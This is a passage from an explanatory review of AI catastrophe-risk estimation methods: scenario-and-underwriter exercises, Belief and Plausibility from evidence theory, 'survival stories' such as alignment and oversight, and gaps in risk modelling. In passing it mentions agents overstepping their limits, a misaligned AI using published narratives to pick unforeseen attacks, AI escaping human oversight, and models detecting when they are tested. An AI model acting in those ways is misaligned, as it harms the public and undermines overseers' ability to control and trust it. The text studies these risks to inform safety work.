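American insurers already have to estimate what imaginary terrorist attacks would cost them. One government exercise described a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and specified the explosive, the radioactive material and the wind direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for AI, repeated many times.

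In each round, one group writes a detailed narrative of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who judge risks for insurers, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency running the exercise multiplies the two figures, adds the result to its running estimate of the total risk, publishes it and commissions another narrative.

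If the underwriters expect a certain kind of grid failure once every 1,000 years, at a cost of £1 trillion, that failure adds £1 billion a year to the expected losses. An analyst who counts only past events would add nothing, because such a failure has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues want to correct what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst thing so far.

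They keep the two groups apart because people who spend their time imagining disasters may come to overestimate them. Underwriters who had no part in writing a story can judge it sceptically and give it a rate close to zero. In the paper's mathematical model, this works only if the underwriters correct exaggerated stories well enough. If they are as anxious as the writers, a single inflated estimate could push the total past the point where a regulator would delay or ban AI. That is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the inflated one.

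Separating the people who write a narrative from those who estimate its probability may not be enough. The forecasters in Istanbul had not written the story about Poland, yet they rated the more detailed event as more likely. Underwriters reading a detailed AI narrative could make the same mistake. The agency could check for this by giving other underwriters a one-sentence version and comparing the two groups' estimates.

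A second difficulty is that the storylines are so specific. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is practically zero, so underwriters would have to decide what range of similar attacks it represents. If two storylines represent overlapping ranges, adding them together counts some of the danger twice. The Atlanta exercise avoids this problem because it is mainly about losses. It is good evidence that insurers can estimate the damage from an imagined attack, but not that they can estimate how often such attacks will happen.

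The most serious weakness is that nobody can check the estimates unless a catastrophe occurs. The model treats the underwriters' errors as random, so they tend to cancel out, but a bias that all the underwriters shared would remain however many rounds they completed. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one disaster may trigger another, which their simple version ignores. A misaligned AI could also read the published narratives and choose a kind of attack that people had not imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some narratives private.

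A narrative can help officials see where to intervene even if its probability is unknown or wrongly estimated. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. If AI companies monitored requests for such help, security agencies could check laboratories and stop the attack before it began.

### Belief and Plausibility

Underwriters would have to give a single rate for an event even if they knew almost nothing about it. Lohn wants experts to use evidence theory, a branch of mathematics, to show how much they don't know.

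He illustrates it with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Only two faces are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who wanted a single probability might assume that the hidden faces are like the visible ones and answer 1/3.

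The same method divides an expert's view into support for a catastrophe, support against it and ignorance, which together add up to one:

Belief = support for

Plausibility = 1 − support against

Probability = support for / (support for + support against)

Two experts can therefore give the same probability with very different amounts of evidence. One who says 25 per cent may have support of 0.25 for a catastrophe, 0.75 against it and no ignorance. Another who says 25 per cent may have figures of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The second expert has almost no evidence, but it divides in the same proportion.

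The method could also reveal some agreement between people whose estimates are far apart. Lohn points out that the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project, despite the 250-fold gap between their estimates, could both have had a Belief of 0.0005 if the skeptics saw much more evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked either group for its Belief, so this is only a mathematical possibility, and the reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

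### Combining two experts

Lohn then imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident that a catastrophe will happen. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 per cent mean.

Suppose the remaining 0.85 and 0.80 represent pure ignorance. The experts are then like two witnesses who may be unreliable. The chance that both are unreliable is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, which leaves a combined Belief of 0.32. An unreliable witness's accusation is not evidence of innocence, so neither expert provides evidence against a catastrophe, and Plausibility is 1.

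Now suppose the remainders are evidence that no catastrophe will happen. Multiplying the experts' support for a catastrophe gives 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and multiplying their support against it gives 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports a catastrophe and the other's opposes it. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042.

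Lohn also tries a version in which the analyst considers each expert only 30 per cent reliable and counts the rest as ignorance.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Some of each | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
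| Some of each | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The combined Belief ranges from 0.03 to 0.32, even though the experts' original figures stay the same. Most of that range comes from different interpretations of the remainder, which the analyst could settle by asking the experts what they meant. The choice of rule is harder to settle, and Lohn accepts that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

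Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts mostly read the same papers and follow the same incidents, so the rules count some evidence twice. For experts with shared evidence, Lohn suggests a different calculation that works more like an average. In the version with 30 per cent reliability, it gives a Belief of 0.052, which lies between the two experts' adjusted figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

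Belief and Plausibility may be more useful for a single link in a storyline than for catastrophe as a whole. In the misalignment storyline, Belief should be high for the link in which agents overstep their limits, because researchers have seen this happen many times. The link in which AI causes irreversible harm has low Belief and high Plausibility, because nobody has seen this happen or shown that it couldn't. A low probability alone would not distinguish a link that researchers had tested and found weak from an untested one.

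But almost anything that nobody has studied will have high Plausibility. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively, which would be a mistake if the figures reflected only a lack of research. Such figures also don't settle a decision that depends on a threshold. Ministers who would buy a safeguard if the risk were above 1 per cent would learn little from a Belief of 0.1 per cent and a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent.

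### The chance that every route to safety fails

Most AI storylines end in disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start instead with four ways in which humanity could survive for the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
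- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed only if all four land tails. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first route fails, multiplied by the chance that each later route fails given that all the earlier ones have.

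Someone who gives each of the four routes a 50 per cent chance of working, if it is needed, gets a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent, chance of catastrophe. At 90 per cent each, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, and at 10 per cent each it is about 66 per cent. People who use this method can still disagree widely, but optimists have to say which route they are relying on. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who considers the risk negligible must be unreasonably confident in these routes.

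They think oversight is especially difficult because small risks accumulate over a long period. For example, if oversight had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 years would be about 63 per cent.

The routes can also interfere with one another. A serious accident might lead governments to ban dangerous research, so a safety measure that prevents the accident could make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues want safety researchers to plan how to use an accident, or a near miss, to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

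The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every safe future. Suppose many powerful AI systems exist and most are misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity might then survive without a plateau, alignment or any human oversight. Cappelen and colleagues count this as an extreme case of oversight, but Dung replies that this doesn't help if people don't think of such a future when they estimate the chance that oversight will work. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" wouldn't help either, because nobody can estimate the probability of futures they haven't thought of.

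Leaving out a safe future makes the risk look too high. If rivalry between AI systems had a 20 per cent chance of saving humanity after the other four routes to survival had failed, the 6.25 per cent estimate would fall to 5 per cent. Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too low, because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Dung therefore suggests using survival stories to set an upper limit on the risk and stories of destruction to set a lower one. If the lower limit were above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

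That is a useful check, but the limits are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. Listing too many steps can lower Carlsmith's estimate, as can not fully imagining that the earlier steps have gone badly, and both errors could also make the upper limit too low. For example, a world that had failed to ban dangerous AI and to align it would probably be bad at oversight too.

Both limits must also refer to the same outcome over the same period. Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the 6.25 per cent from the coin example cannot be used together as limits, because Carlsmith was estimating the risk by 2070, while the survival stories cover thousands of years.

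### What risk modellers still lack

Jackson and colleagues, who include Lohn and some of the researchers behind SaferAI's step-by-step cyber models, reported on a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling. They found that scenario writers and probability estimators often work separately. As a result, the estimators measure whatever they have data on, even if it isn't the step that matters most, and the writers produce scenarios that can't be used to compare risks or set limits. Carpenter and colleagues would keep the two groups separate but send every narrative to the underwriters.

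The available data are poor. A benchmark, or standard test, can show that an AI has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Reporting of real incidents is selective, damage estimates vary widely, and records often omit whether AI played any part. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from.

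To measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers need to know what attackers can do without it. That is becoming harder to learn because fewer attacks will be made without AI as it becomes part of ordinary work. Researchers may eventually have to rely on trials with recruited volunteers, like the laboratory study of novices.

Modellers also disagree about what form a model should take. Some use fault trees, as Barrett and Baum did, and others use Bayesian networks, which makes their results hard to compare even when they model the same danger. Standard Bayesian networks can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving after an attack and attackers then changing their methods. They also need many more estimates as they grow. If an event depends on ten others, each of which either happens or doesn't, the modeller needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

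Most current models avoid some of this work by assuming that their uncertain quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose there are either 100 or 1,000 attackers, and each makes one attempt with a success rate of either 2 or 20 per cent. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average number of successful attacks is about 60. But if a better AI would raise both figures together, so that both are low or both are high, the average is 101, and the chance of the worst case rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

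These gaps also affect regulation. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what counts as the "state of the art" modelling called for in the European Union's code of practice.
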